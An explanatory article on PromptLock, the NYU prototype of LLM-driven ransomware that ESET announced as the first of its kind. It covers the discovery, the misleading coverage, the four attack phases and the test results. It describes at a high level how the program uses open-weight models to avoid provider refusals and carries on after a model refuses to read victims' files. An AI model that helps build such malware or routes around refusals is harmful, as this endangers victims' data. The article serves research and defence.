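# PromptLock: the NYU research prototype announced as the first AI-powered ransomware

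## How a university prototype was announced as the first AI-powered ransomware

In August 2025, the Slovak cybersecurity company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by artificial intelligence, which it named PromptLock. One of its researchers had found the program, a small set of files, on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. About a week later, ESET heard from a group at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering that had written the program as a research project called Ransomware 3.0 and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. There is no sign that anyone ever used it against a victim.

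People still cite PromptLock, partly as an early working example of malware that consults a language model while it runs, and partly because of the initial confusion over what it was. When Google's threat analysts later reported malware of this kind in real use, they also discussed the NYU prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. That article describes the prototype as "initially mistaken for an active threat" by ESET, and most retellings agree. ESET's statements in those first days were more guarded than that, though some were more alarming than a proof of concept would seem to justify.

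### Ransomware and language models

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) divide the history of ransomware into three generations. The first, which they trace to the AIDS Trojan of 1989, encrypted files and sold the victim the key. In the second, groups such as Maze and LockBit also copied the files and threatened to publish them, so even a victim with good backups had a reason to pay. In the third, which the NYU team proposes and demonstrates, a language model runs the attack.

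A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text, including program code, in response to written instructions. Most people use one through a company's servers, where the company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own hardware, without the maker seeing what they ask of it. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, a download of about 14 gigabytes. Raz and colleagues chose open models because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware, and because an attacker could run open models on ordinary hardware without depending on anyone else's service.

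"AI-powered" is a loose label for malware and can include programs that a chatbot only helped write before the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of PromptLock mentioned one such case, where someone had used Anthropic's model Claude to develop and refine several variants of ransomware. PromptLock is LLM-enabled malware in a narrower sense, because it calls a model during the attack. Its program file contains written instructions instead of finished attack code. When it runs, it sends these instructions to the model, receives short scripts in the programming language Lua, and executes them on the victim's machine.

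Defenders were worried because the scripts come out differently each time. Antivirus software relies in part on signatures, fixed patterns that identify known malicious files, and a script that exists for a few seconds on one machine provides no such pattern. But Anton Cherepanov, the ESET researcher who found the samples, pointed out in an interview with ESET that the program requesting the scripts stays the same from one run to the next, so security products can still flag it.

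### The upload and the discovery

The NYU team began research in late July 2025 and finished its evaluation by the end of August, according to Washington Square News (2025), the university's student newspaper. Ramesh Karri, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, led the project, and Md Raz, a doctoral student, was the paper's lead author. Raz told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*) that during final testing the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a site researchers use to check whether antivirus engines recognise a file. He said none of the major vendors' products recognised it.

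Uploading a file to VirusTotal also lets other researchers see it, and many of them watch the site for new threats. In a press release on Ramesh Karri's NYU Tandon faculty profile, the university acknowledges that the NYU team's files looked like functional ransomware "with no indication of their academic origin".

Raz and colleagues state in the paper that "no usable ransomware samples were released", and Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld scripts, model requests and behavioural data from the public for fear that attackers would use them. But the program was on a site whose purpose includes sharing samples. The paper's statement holds only if the uploaded files do not count as usable. The university takes that position, calling the prototype non-functional outside the laboratory.

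Cherepanov checks new VirusTotal uploads every day for malware that is novel or that nobody has detected yet. Accounts differ on when he found these files. He gave the date as 25 August in CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, but Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) puts the discovery on the morning of 26 August and the announcement later that day. According to Griffin (2025), in *First of a kind Ransomware with an AI Engine discovered by researchers*, Cherepanov said that ESET went public 18 hours after the samples were picked up on VirusTotal. Both dates may be roughly right if the files appeared there on the 25th and he examined them the next morning, but this is a reconstruction that relies on Griffin's blog, which is a weak source.

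Cherepanov analysed the malware with his colleague Peter Strýček. ESET eventually listed seven files, four built for Linux and three for Windows. Some of what the two researchers saw suggested that this was not a working criminal operation. The instructions for the ransom note included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. An extortionist would never receive money sent there, so the address looks like a placeholder. The function for destroying files was unfinished. All Cherepanov could tell CyberScoop about the files' origin was that they had been uploaded from somewhere in the United States.

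The last of these is weak evidence, since someone other than the author may have uploaded the file. The other two support ESET's reading that this was a proof of concept (software built to show that something can be done) or a work in progress. But they were not enough to tell a student's experiment from a criminal's first draft, because someone building real ransomware might also leave a dummy address in place until the rest was ready.

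### What ESET claimed

ESET first announced PromptLock on 26 August in a series of messages on X, which Paganini (2025) used as the source for *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware* the next day. ESET wrote that multiple indicators suggested a proof of concept or work in progress "rather than fully operational malware deployed in the wild", but that it believed it had a responsibility to inform the security community. Malware is "in the wild" when it is found in use against real victims, rather than only in a laboratory or a sample collection.

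In a longer blog post, ESET (2025) repeated its claim that PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware and its caveat that the malware "was not spotted in actual attacks". The caveat was there before ESET added a correction to the post, since the same sentence appears in PrimeTel's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), a reprint dated 28 August.

The press release of 27 August was more alarming than the blog post. In it ESET (2025) still considered PromptLock a proof of concept, but immediately added that "the threat it represents is very real". The company called the find "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" and wrote that early variants had "already surfaced" on VirusTotal, which suggests that later ones were coming. In the blog post ESET had written that file destruction appeared not to have been implemented yet, while the press release described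 the destructive function as "already embedded in the code, though it remains inactive for now". Both descriptions may be accurate, but only the second suggests that the function would eventually be activated.

Cherepanov was calmer in the company's own interview and said that the current implementation "does not pose a serious threat". This does not strictly contradict the press release, because a harmless program can be a sign of future danger, but a hurried reader would probably have missed the distinction.

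In August, ESET said that it knew of no earlier AI-powered ransomware, had seen no attack using this one, and expected criminals to build on the idea. It did not claim to know who had written the files. Some headlines also used the word "first" too broadly. Raz and colleagues cite BlackMamba, an earlier prototype that used a model to generate a keylogger as it ran.

Much of the early coverage missed these distinctions. CyberScoop's first report opened with ESET claiming to have identified AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", but several paragraphs later quoted the company saying the opposite. Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, also wrote that it was found in the wild. Some reporters may have meant only that the files were found on a public website rather than in ESET's laboratory, but the term does not mean that in security writing.

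Headlines made stronger claims than the articles under them. Tom's Hardware used the subheading of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* to credit "hackers" with finding a use for local AI models, an attribution ESET had not made. TechRadar promised in the full headline of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* to explain why everyone should worry, but the article called the software a proof of concept. ITPro reported as good news that the malware did not seem fully functional, and quoted at length ESET's caveat, which was available to reporters on the first day.

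### The correction

The NYU paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 August, two days after ESET's first messages. Raz told CyberScoop that ESET's discovery, and the press reports that followed, had led the team to announce the project sooner than planned. Anyone could now have compared the paper with ESET's description and seen the likeness, but ESET seems not to have done so at once, or at least it changed nothing in public. Zawya (2025) carried the press release again from Dubai on 29 August, and it still called the threat "very real".

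ESET added its correction to the blog post on 3 September. It wrote that the NYU researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles the PromptLock samples discovered on VirusTotal". ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

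These dates are hard to square with the university's version. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET announced its discovery "only to learn two days later" that the files were a research prototype. The paper is dated two days after the announcement, as is the university's news item about the research, according to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights*. But Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) places the contact with ESET in the week after the paper's publication, which means the first days of September. The files' origin was therefore public two days after the announcement, but ESET did not acknowledge it until six days after that. Someone at the company may have read the paper earlier, but there is no public record of it.

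ESET's blog update used the phrase "closely resembles" and did not say that the NYU team had made the files ESET found. The university states outright that its researchers uploaded the prototype and that ESET then discovered it. CyberScoop reported that ESET had updated its posts to note NYU's authorship, which is firmer than the wording of the blog update.

There is little reason to doubt NYU's account. Its prototype and ESET's samples share a programming language (Go), the Lua scripts, the unusual encryption algorithm SPECK, and the OpenAI model, and the samples were uploaded from the United States, where NYU is. However, the paper describes a file-destroying function that worked in most test runs, while ESET found that function unfinished. The team was still testing when it uploaded the files, so ESET may have found an earlier build.

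Not all coverage reflected the correction. The Hacker News (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine added updates to their original articles, and the second CyberScoop report, dated 5 September by the OECD incident monitor's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), gave NYU's account in full. That same day, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) still presented the find as a new ransomware variant and a turning point in cybercriminal methods.

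By then a second inaccuracy had begun to spread, this one about what ESET had concluded. NYU's press release said ESET had initially believed the ransomware was "being developed by malicious actors". iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, written after an approach from the NYU researchers, presented this belief as a finding by ESET that the files were functional ransomware from malicious actors. Washington Square News reported that ESET believed hackers were responsible, and Digital Watch's *Ransomware 3.0 raises alarm over AI-generated cyber threats* said ESET had identified the files as live malware.

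None of this appears in what ESET published in August, although its press release mentioned cybercriminals, and a reader could fairly infer that ESET suspected some. Cherepanov and Strýček may have done so, since the phrase "work in progress" implies that someone was developing the malware. But the firm claim that ESET was deceived comes largely from NYU, where it supported Raz's argument in the university's press release that the prototype was "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". ESET didn't know where the files came from and described them in language that suited a criminal origin, but it correctly judged on the first day that PromptLock was not operational malware.

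## How the prototype works and how well it performed

The Ransomware 3.0 prototype is a Go program with very little attack code of its own. It works through a list of tasks written in plain English. For some tasks the model returns a Lua script, and for others it returns a judgment, such as which of the victim's files look valuable. The program passes this judgment on to the next task.

The prototype relies almost entirely on natural-language instructions, though Raz and colleagues write in their paper's summary that it needs nothing else. It also has a fixed routine for uploading stolen files, which runs if the model's script fails, and built-in RSA code, which encrypts the file keys so that only the attacker can recover them. The instructions for encrypting files outline the algorithm, so the model only has to translate a published cipher into Lua.

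Lua suits this design because its interpreter is small enough to build into the program. Scripts can then run in memory on machines with no programming tools installed, and iTnews reported that they ran unmodified on Windows, Linux and Raspberry Pi systems. But models see much less Lua than Python in training. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller models on attack tasks in both languages and found statistically significant differences between the languages.

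### The four phases

An attack starts with reconnaissance. The model writes one script that collects basic facts about the machine, such as its operating system and the user's name, and another that lists every file in the user's home folders. In the next phase, which the NYU team calls leverage, the model picks out the files on the list that are likely to be sensitive. It then writes a script to open them and summarises their contents.

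In the third phase, launch, the model chooses a payload, the part of malware that does the damage, from three options: copying the files to the attacker's server, encrypting them, or overwriting and deleting them. It then writes the script for that payload. In the last phase, notify, it writes a ransom note that is supposed to address the victim personally and mention specific files.

After running a script, the program sends the log back to the model with the criteria for success. The model outputs either a confirmation that the script worked or a description of what needs fixing. If the script failed, the program prompts the model for a corrected version. This loop does the job of a human operator who reads an error message and tries again. In the tests, the reconnaissance scripts rarely needed a second attempt, while the payload scripts needed slightly more attempts.

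This check can miss failures because the model evaluates a script by its log. A script that finishes without an error can pass even if it did the wrong thing to the files, which seems to have happened with much of the encryption.

### Where the model runs

According to an ESET statement quoted by The Hacker News, PromptLock does not download its model, gpt-oss-20b, and an attacker can instead connect the compromised network to a server that runs it. The statement clarified ESET's (2025) earlier blog post, which said that PromptLock uses the model "locally". That is easy to read as meaning on the victim's own computer. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock* interpreted it that way and concluded that Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, would have to run on the victim's system, and that typical computers lack the resources for this. But it also reported that ESET had seen the malware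 send requests over the local network, perhaps to a machine that relayed them to a server outside.

The NYU experiments used the same arrangement on a small scale. According to the paper, the prototype connected from another machine over a local network to a server with a 64-core processor, 500 GB of memory and two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors (GPUs). This may describe only the larger model's server, because the two models ran on different hardware, according to a later passage. In a real attack, the attacker would control the server, which could be anywhere.

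"Local" therefore means only that the attacker runs the model instead of buying access from a company such as OpenAI. The malware still needs to reach the model's server from the first task onwards, so a network that blocked the connection would stop the attack before it listed any files.

Putting the model on the victim's machine would be difficult. The smaller of the two models the NYU team used, gpt-oss-20b, is a 14 GB download. It needs 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, takes up about 65 GB and needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

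Researchers at Splunk, which makes security monitoring software, tried running both the malware and its model on modest hardware. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, Splunk's report, describes a Windows 11 virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores. The researchers redirected requests from the sample's fixed server address to their own copy of Ollama. The model responded so slowly that requests timed out, and they submitted the instructions by hand instead. They judged it unfeasible for malware to download such a large model to a victim's computer, and they took the choice of model as a hint that the sample was a research project.

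A much smaller model might fit inside the malware itself. Hortea, Romano and colleagues tested seven models with at most 1.5 billion parameters; gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion. In the most favourable set-up, the largest of the seven always produced a working script for listing directories within five attempts. But in an earlier study by the same four researchers, *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026), the same model produced a working Lua script for a similar task in only 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. The result evidently depends heavily on how the researchers frame the task. Even after the better result, they considered these models too demanding for widespread use in malware.

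In the later paper, Hortea and colleagues also write that the models behind Ransomware 3.0 need "server-class hardware". This is fair for gpt-oss-120b but slightly overstated for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI designed to run on consumer machines. Still, gpt-oss-20b needs 16 GB of memory, which few office computers have to spare, and a victim would probably notice a program using that much.

### How the team tested it

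Raz and colleagues tested the prototype in three environments. Two were virtual machines, a Windows 10 personal computer and an Ubuntu company server. The third was an industrial controller, for which they used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. For each environment they assembled ten sets of 200 to 500 files and hid ten sensitive files in each set. They report thirty runs in total, but each model's results in each environment are multiples of ten per cent, so they seem to have tested each model on all thirty sets.

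The names of the planted files often indicated their contents. The paper's examples include Tax_Return_2024_Final.pdf and iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv. People do name files like this, but a real computer also holds sensitive material under names like "scan0043", so the prototype's task was probably easier in the laboratory than it would have been elsewhere.

### What worked and what did not

| Result | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
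|---|---|---|
| Files found by the scan | 98% | 98% |
| Planted sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which it extracted file contents | 28 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Theft succeeded (personal computer) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Encryption script ran successfully (company server) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Encryption matched the standard | 1 of those 8 | all |
| Destruction succeeded (industrial controller) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

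Both models found files easily but had more trouble recognising the important ones. On the personal computer, the smaller model identified 78% of the sensitive files and the larger 83%, but on the industrial controller they identified only 38% and 48%. According to the NYU team, this is because a tax return is obviously private, whereas a controller's configuration file may be vital to the machine without looking sensitive. These percentages are the share of planted files that each model identified, and do not account for harmless files it selected by mistake.

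Raz and colleagues also score each step by the share of runs in which it succeeded, but their definition of success in the leverage phase doesn't match their results. They write that success requires identifying all ten sensitive files, yet they report that the larger model succeeded in every run on the controller, where it identified fewer than half of them. The score must reflect a looser standard, so the percentages of files identified are the better guide.

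In all but one run, the models chose the payload that the team considered right for the machine, which was theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller. The exception was a server run in which the smaller model chose both theft and encryption. The near-perfect score is less impressive because the models were picking from three options and their instructions included guidelines for the choice. Some of the score may simply reflect the models following those guidelines.

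According to the paper's text, theft, encryption and destruction succeeded in 65%, 85% and 95% of runs. The last two figures match the detailed results, but the first does not. On the personal computer, theft worked in five of the smaller model's ten runs and seven of the larger model's ten, or 60% overall. Including the one server run in which the smaller model also stole files raises the rate only to 62%. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the team's argument, but 60% is the safer number to quote.

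The larger model refused between 68% and 86% of requests for a script to read out the contents of sensitive files, depending on the environment. It also refused 12% of requests to destroy files and up to 20% of requests for a ransom note, but eventually complied in each of those cases. The smaller model refused no requests. The refusals to extract contents did not stop an attack, because the model had already selected its targets from the list of files, and the program could continue without their contents.

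The two models differed most in how well they handled encryption. The prototype uses SPECK, a compact cipher that a model can write in a short script without a cryptographic library. The larger model always implemented it correctly. The smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its script ran successfully. In the other seven, it made small errors, such as reversing the order of bytes, so the encrypted files did not match the standard. Raz and colleagues note that an attacker could usually adapt the decryption program to such errors, but that in rare cases the encryption might be weak or the files unrecoverable. They conclude that this step needs a larger model.

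But Anton Cherepanov told ESET's interviewer that the code in the samples ESET found refers to the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and the sample that Splunk tested called the same model. Splunk's researchers also found that the encryption script they obtained from it worked only after "minor tweaks". If a criminal had used PromptLock as it stood, victims could well have lost their files, and the criminal would have had trouble restoring them. Victims have little reason to pay a ransom if they learn that payment doesn't restore their files.

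Neither model was ideal for an attacker, because one encrypted properly but often refused to read the victim's files, while the other read them but usually got the encryption wrong. A criminal could presumably use both, or a different model, but the team did not test a combination.

### One run from start to finish

The paper describes one attack in detail. The team set up a company server inside SaMOSA, a sandbox (an isolated machine for observing malware) that some team members had built, and ran the prototype with gpt-oss-120b. About 15 seconds in, the program was collecting facts about the machine, and by 27 seconds it was listing files. At 31 seconds the model began choosing targets, and it identified nine of the ten sensitive files.

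The program then prompted the model for a script to read those files. The model refused on the grounds that this would expose private data, and kept refusing as the program repeated the request for about 12 seconds. The program moved on, and the model chose encryption. At about 75 seconds, the model's script began encrypting all nine files.

The refusal did affect the ransom note, which was not personalised because the program had no file contents to give the model. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's overall results, in which both models "consistently produced personalized ransom notes" and every note counts as a success. The larger model extracted file contents in only seven of its thirty runs, so most of its notes must also have been written without them. Perhaps the team counted a note as personalised if it mentioned the victim's name or file names.

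The sample note in the paper's appendix, generated by the smaller model, suggests that the standard was not strict. The ransom is 0.75 bitcoin, which the note values at about $25,000. Bitcoin was trading above $100,000 in August 2025, so the ransom was worth more than $75,000. The note does address the victim by name and refer to particular documents, which could well frighten someone into paying. The payment address is linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, as is the one ESET found in its samples, which is another reason to believe that the two programs have the same origin.

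During the attack, the sandbox also recorded network traffic below 30 KB per second and none of the heavy reading and writing that often gives ransomware away. Raz and colleagues attribute this to the model's strategy of attacking only valuable files. That is plausible, but any program that encrypts only nine files will produce little activity. The recording was also incomplete. The team plotted only the 15 most frequent kinds of system call (requests a program makes to the operating system), and file writes were missing from the plot even though the attack had overwritten nine files.

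### What a run costs

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which companies bill for the use of a model. Raz and colleagues put the cost at about $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest commercial model. iTnews repeated the figure, but it appears to be too high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, 23,000 tokens would cost between about 3 cents, if all were input, and 23 cents, if all were output.

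The error overstates the attack's cost, so correcting it slightly strengthens the team's case that such attacks would be cheap. The token count is plausible. In a study of code variation, Hortea and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write and test data-stealing programs before an attack. They needed about 8,100 tokens for each working program, or 40,600 when they asked for every version to differ from earlier ones.

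The comparison with GPT-5 is hypothetical, since the prototype ran on open-weight models. Raz and colleagues write that smaller open-weight models can bring the cost down to zero, which is true of the fees, though someone still has to pay for the server and its electricity. They also argue that an attacker could run the whole operation from "a single commodity server" with a modest open-weight model. But in their own results, a modest model usually gets the encryption wrong, and the larger model that gets it right needs an expensive GPU. Even so, the cost per victim would be tiny compared with the ransom.

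### What the prototype leaves out

The program cannot break into a victim's machine. Someone would first have to steal a password, trick an employee or exploit a flaw in the victim's software, and then start the program. Raz and colleagues describe the attack as running without human involvement, but this applies only once the program is on the machine.

The prototype has only the permissions of the account that started it, because it does not attempt privilege escalation, the step by which an intruder gains an administrator's powers. It also doesn't spread to other computers on the network. An attack on a company usually depends on both escalating privileges and spreading, because encrypting one employee's home folder is much less disruptive than encrypting every server, which can halt the business. The prototype also lacks persistence, meaning it cannot survive a restart, and it uses no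 advanced techniques to evade security software.

The attack ends with the ransom note. The prototype cannot negotiate with the victim, which criminals often do for days in real cases. The team suggests negotiation and running several payloads at once as possible additions, and writes that persistence or exploits for software flaws would bring the system closer to real ransomware.

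## Useful warning or hype: the main views

ESET, the NYU team and their critics agree that PromptLock was a laboratory prototype that nobody used in an attack. They disagree about whether it deserved the attention it received. ESET and NYU argue that the prototype showed something new and that the publicity helped defenders. The critics argue that security companies and journalists too often present weak experiments as threats, and some count PromptLock as an example.

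### The case for the warning

ESET's main defence is that its claim was about the software and remains true whoever wrote the code. ESET argued in its blog post that "regardless of the intent behind PromptLock", the discovery showed how AI could automate the stages of a ransomware attack "at a speed and scale once thought impossible". The prototype worked slowly and could not spread to other machines, so it gives little support for the claim about speed and scale. But a working demonstration can reveal a real danger even if its author meant no harm.

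Anton Cherepanov, who found the samples, made the case more carefully and was worried about better versions that someone might build later. He told The Stack, in *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*, that the tool highlighted a "significant shift in the cyber threat landscape" and that such threats could make detection much harder "if properly implemented".

ESET's reasoning weakens its claim to have found the first AI-powered ransomware. If a prototype counts whatever its author's purpose, then MalTerminal may count too. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes MalTerminal as a ransomware and remote-access concept from 2023 or 2024, and almost certainly a harmless experiment. MalTerminal generated code when a person asked for it, so it was much less automated than PromptLock, but the term "AI-powered ransomware" is broad enough to cover both. ESET may still have been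 right that PromptLock was the first known case, because reports about MalTerminal also date from the second half of 2025.

Raz and colleagues at NYU wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to demonstrate a complete ransomware attack run by a language model and to evaluate how it behaved. That claim is much narrower than Splunk's and harder to dispute. In its *Analytics Story*, a page about its detection rules, Splunk calls PromptLock the first known malware to use generative AI to carry out an attack, which overlooks the earlier BlackMamba prototype.

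ESET has continued to publicise PromptLock since learning that it was an NYU prototype. In a press release on 16 December 2025, ESET (2025) said that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" in the second half of the year, citing the discovery of PromptLock as the evidence. The ESET report behind the press release links to the NYU paper, so the company was not hiding the origin. Still, a laboratory prototype is an odd example of that move, especially as Google's analysts had already seen Russian state hackers use LLM-enabled malware against Ukraine in June. In its findings for the first half of 2026, reposted in MalwareTips' *ESET tracks rise in malicious AI skills and adaptable malware*, ESET still refers to "the first AI-powered ransomware in 2025", though it describes malware of this kind as rare.

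Md Raz, the NYU paper's lead author, defends the episode as useful. He told CyberScoop that it was "definitely a stroke of luck" that the team had put the program on VirusTotal, because people then began discussing the technique and how to defend against it. He added that "the fact that it was presented as in the wild really made coverage widespread". This candid remark weakens his argument, because it means the warning spread partly because it was wrong. Security teams may also have spent time looking for a criminal campaign that did not exist. Nobody seems to have measured either the benefit or the harm.

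Raz also told iTnews that the immediate concern over the prototype "shows how seriously we must take AI-enabled threats". That doesn't follow, because people were alarmed by reports of a new criminal tool and would probably have been alarmed even if the tool had been poor.

A better argument is that criminals were going to try this anyway. In NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, Raz warns that real attackers are probably developing similar tools. If so, defenders benefited from seeing a harmless version early. Cherepanov similarly told Bloomberg Law that ESET makes its announcements so that organisations can use them to update their defences.

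Some defensive work followed. Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files that expose an intruder, restricting connections to AI services, and training models to recognise abuse. Splunk used the sample to put together six detection rules for its customers. One looks for large numbers of deleted files and another for uploads made with a common file-transfer tool. Both would also catch conventional malware, and the first might miss a program that destroys only a few carefully chosen files. The benefit to defenders was therefore modest, and it came partly from the upload of the sample, since Splunk needed the program itself for its tests.

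NYU's supporters can also point to the OECD, whose monitor of AI incidents classed the prototype as an "AI hazard". In the monitor's terms, a hazard could plausibly lead to harm, while an incident has already caused some. The classification is correct, but it is a weak endorsement because an AI system generated the reasoning behind it and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. The same system labelled two of the five articles listed under the entry as incidents. One was a report by the South African broadcaster eNCA, dated 6 September, about the "first ever AI powered ransomware". The system's explanation was that the software directly harmed people by locking their data. It had evidently treated the prototype as ransomware used in a real attack, as many readers had.

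### How Google cited the prototype

PromptLock returned to the news on 5 November 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a report on how attackers use AI. The group announced that adversaries no longer use AI only to be more productive and "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". PromptLock is one of five malware families that GTIG "detected in 2025", according to a table in the section "Threat Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities".

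The table entry in GTIG's report describes PromptLock as ransomware for several operating systems, "identified as a proof of concept", and gives its status as "Experimental". The report doesn't discuss PromptLock outside the table and never names NYU or ESET.

The entry is accurate, but its place in the table is misleading. A university research team is not a threat actor in the usual sense, and its prototype is not an example of adversaries deploying malware. GTIG gives the status "Experimental" both to PromptLock and to PromptFlux, a program by an unknown author whose file names suggested a financial motive. A reader of the table therefore cannot tell that one experiment came from a university and the other apparently from a criminal. By November, GTIG could easily have added PromptLock's origin, since ESET had published its correction two months earlier.

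GTIG's main finding doesn't depend on PromptLock, however. The analysts named PromptFlux and PromptSteal, the program used against Ukraine, as examples of malware that calls a model while it runs. In their table of five families, which includes PromptLock, they listed three as already in use.

Some journalists dropped even the distinctions that GTIG had made. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) opens by saying that attackers are deploying AI malware in active operations. It then lists PromptLock with PromptFlux and PromptSteal as part of "a notable first", although GTIG's own sentence named only the other two. The article does not mention NYU. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* calls PromptLock "apparently experimental", but leaves out its origin and ends with alarmed comments from two security vendors.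 Nick Tausek of Swimlane, one of the two, said there was "nothing for security teams to look to as guidance", although the NYU paper, which included measurements and suggested defences, had been public for more than two months.

Other outlets avoided the confusion. Help Net Security opens its article on the Google report by explaining that NYU researchers had developed PromptLock. SecurityWeek's *Malware Now Uses AI During Execution to Mutate and Collect Data* introduces it as a proof of concept "developed by researchers" before turning to the malware that attackers had used. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) presents only PromptFlux and PromptSteal as the new discoveries.

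A later article shows how easily readers could again lose track of PromptLock's origin. O’Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, correctly described PromptLock as a proof of concept with an academic source. But she also quoted Martin Kraemer, an adviser at the security training company KnowBe4, who said that according to Google's researchers PromptLock was "currently in the development and testing phase". GTIG had written this about PromptFlux. Kraemer was trying to reassure readers, but his mistake made a completed university project sound like malware still in development.

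NYU Tandon said in a short news item that Google's findings "confirm that attackers are now creating similar malware". The item has the same headline as Help Net Security's article and much of its wording. Citing Google's report as support is somewhat circular, because Google's list included NYU's own prototype. The three families in actual use do support the general point that attackers had begun to involve language models in their malware, but none of them is ransomware, so they don't confirm the NYU team's more specific prediction.

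### The case that it was hype

Google's report drew criticism the same day. In Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), the security journalist Dan Goodin dismissed all five families, including PromptLock, as unimpressive and easy to detect. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, told Goodin that progress in this kind of malware was very slow after three years of generative AI, and that the samples were not a credible threat.

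The headline of Goodin's article goes too far. GTIG had seen three of the families in operation, and the NYU prototype completed most of its tasks in the laboratory. "AI-developed" is also the wrong description, since GTIG was interested in malware that queries a model while running, whoever wrote it. But Beaumont's complaint doesn't depend on the headline. Criminals can already buy or write effective ransomware, and the Google report gave them no obvious reason to prefer any of these programs.

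John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, defended the report in O'Flaherty's article. He conceded that most of the malware was experimental but called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and predicted that it would soon be practical. His view of the samples is largely compatible with Beaumont's, because Beaumont compared them with professional malware and Hultquist compared them with what attackers had managed a year earlier. They disagree about how much a weak first attempt reveals about later ones, and the samples alone cannot settle that.

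O'Flaherty's article also contains technical objections that apply less well to PromptLock than to the other programs in the table. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, had pointed out on LinkedIn that PromptFlux has no built-in method of evading antivirus software and relies on Google's Gemini model for one. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, said Gemini has no such method either, "so in short, it doesn't work". PromptLock prompts its model for more ordinary things, such as a script that lists or copies files, and the models the NYU team tested could usually provide them.

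David Sancho of Trend Micro argued that malware of this type is fragile because it relies on another company's service, and Google had already disabled the access keys used by PromptFlux. PromptLock uses an open-weight model, so no company can cut off its access in this way.

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, criticises announcements like ESET's more directly. It counts four "first-ever" reports about AI malware between July and November 2025, on MalTerminal, PromptSteal (reported as Lamehug), PromptLock, and an espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude. Other researchers soon criticised many of these claims as academic, experimental or underwhelming. The company concludes that vendors "seem quick to make stronger claims than can be independently verified".

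Recorded Future proposes a five-level scale to separate real threats from marketing. The scale runs from attackers and academics experimenting with AI to AI systems running whole campaigns without human oversight. Recorded Future places PromptLock at Level 1, the lowest, and PromptSteal at Level 3, even though PromptLock gives its model a larger role. PromptSteal asks a model for commands that collect system information and copy documents, whereas PromptLock leaves most of the attack's decisions to its model. Recorded Future evidently gives more weight to whether attackers have used a program than to how much the model does. That is sensible for a company deciding what to defend against now, but a low score is little help in judging whether the NYU design would work if criminals adopted it.

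Hutchins returned to the subject in 2026, by then as a researcher at Expel, a company that sells threat detection. He does not discuss PromptLock in the interview reported in *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), but several of his arguments apply to it. One is that criminals had tools for making code that changes with every run long before language models, and that the security industry responded by watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like. He sees little reason for attackers to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology just because it uses AI".

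This is a strong reply to the claim that PromptLock would defeat antivirus software by generating new scripts each time. It is weaker against the NYU team's other argument, that the program is hard to notice because it touches few files. With an ordinary program, someone would first have to pick those files.

Hutchins also tested how much AI helps attackers of different abilities. When he posed as a beginner, he mostly got malware that did not work. With moderate skill, he got common techniques that antivirus products were likely to catch, and as an expert he only worked a little faster. These results count against the idea that anyone with a chatbot can now write ransomware. But the NYU design partly removes the need for skill, because experts write the instructions once and the person who launches the program does not need their expertise. Hutchins acknowledges this possibility, saying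 that for autonomous malware to exist, somebody would have to build it and make it available. The NYU team built a version that covers the attack after the break-in, and did not intend to distribute it.

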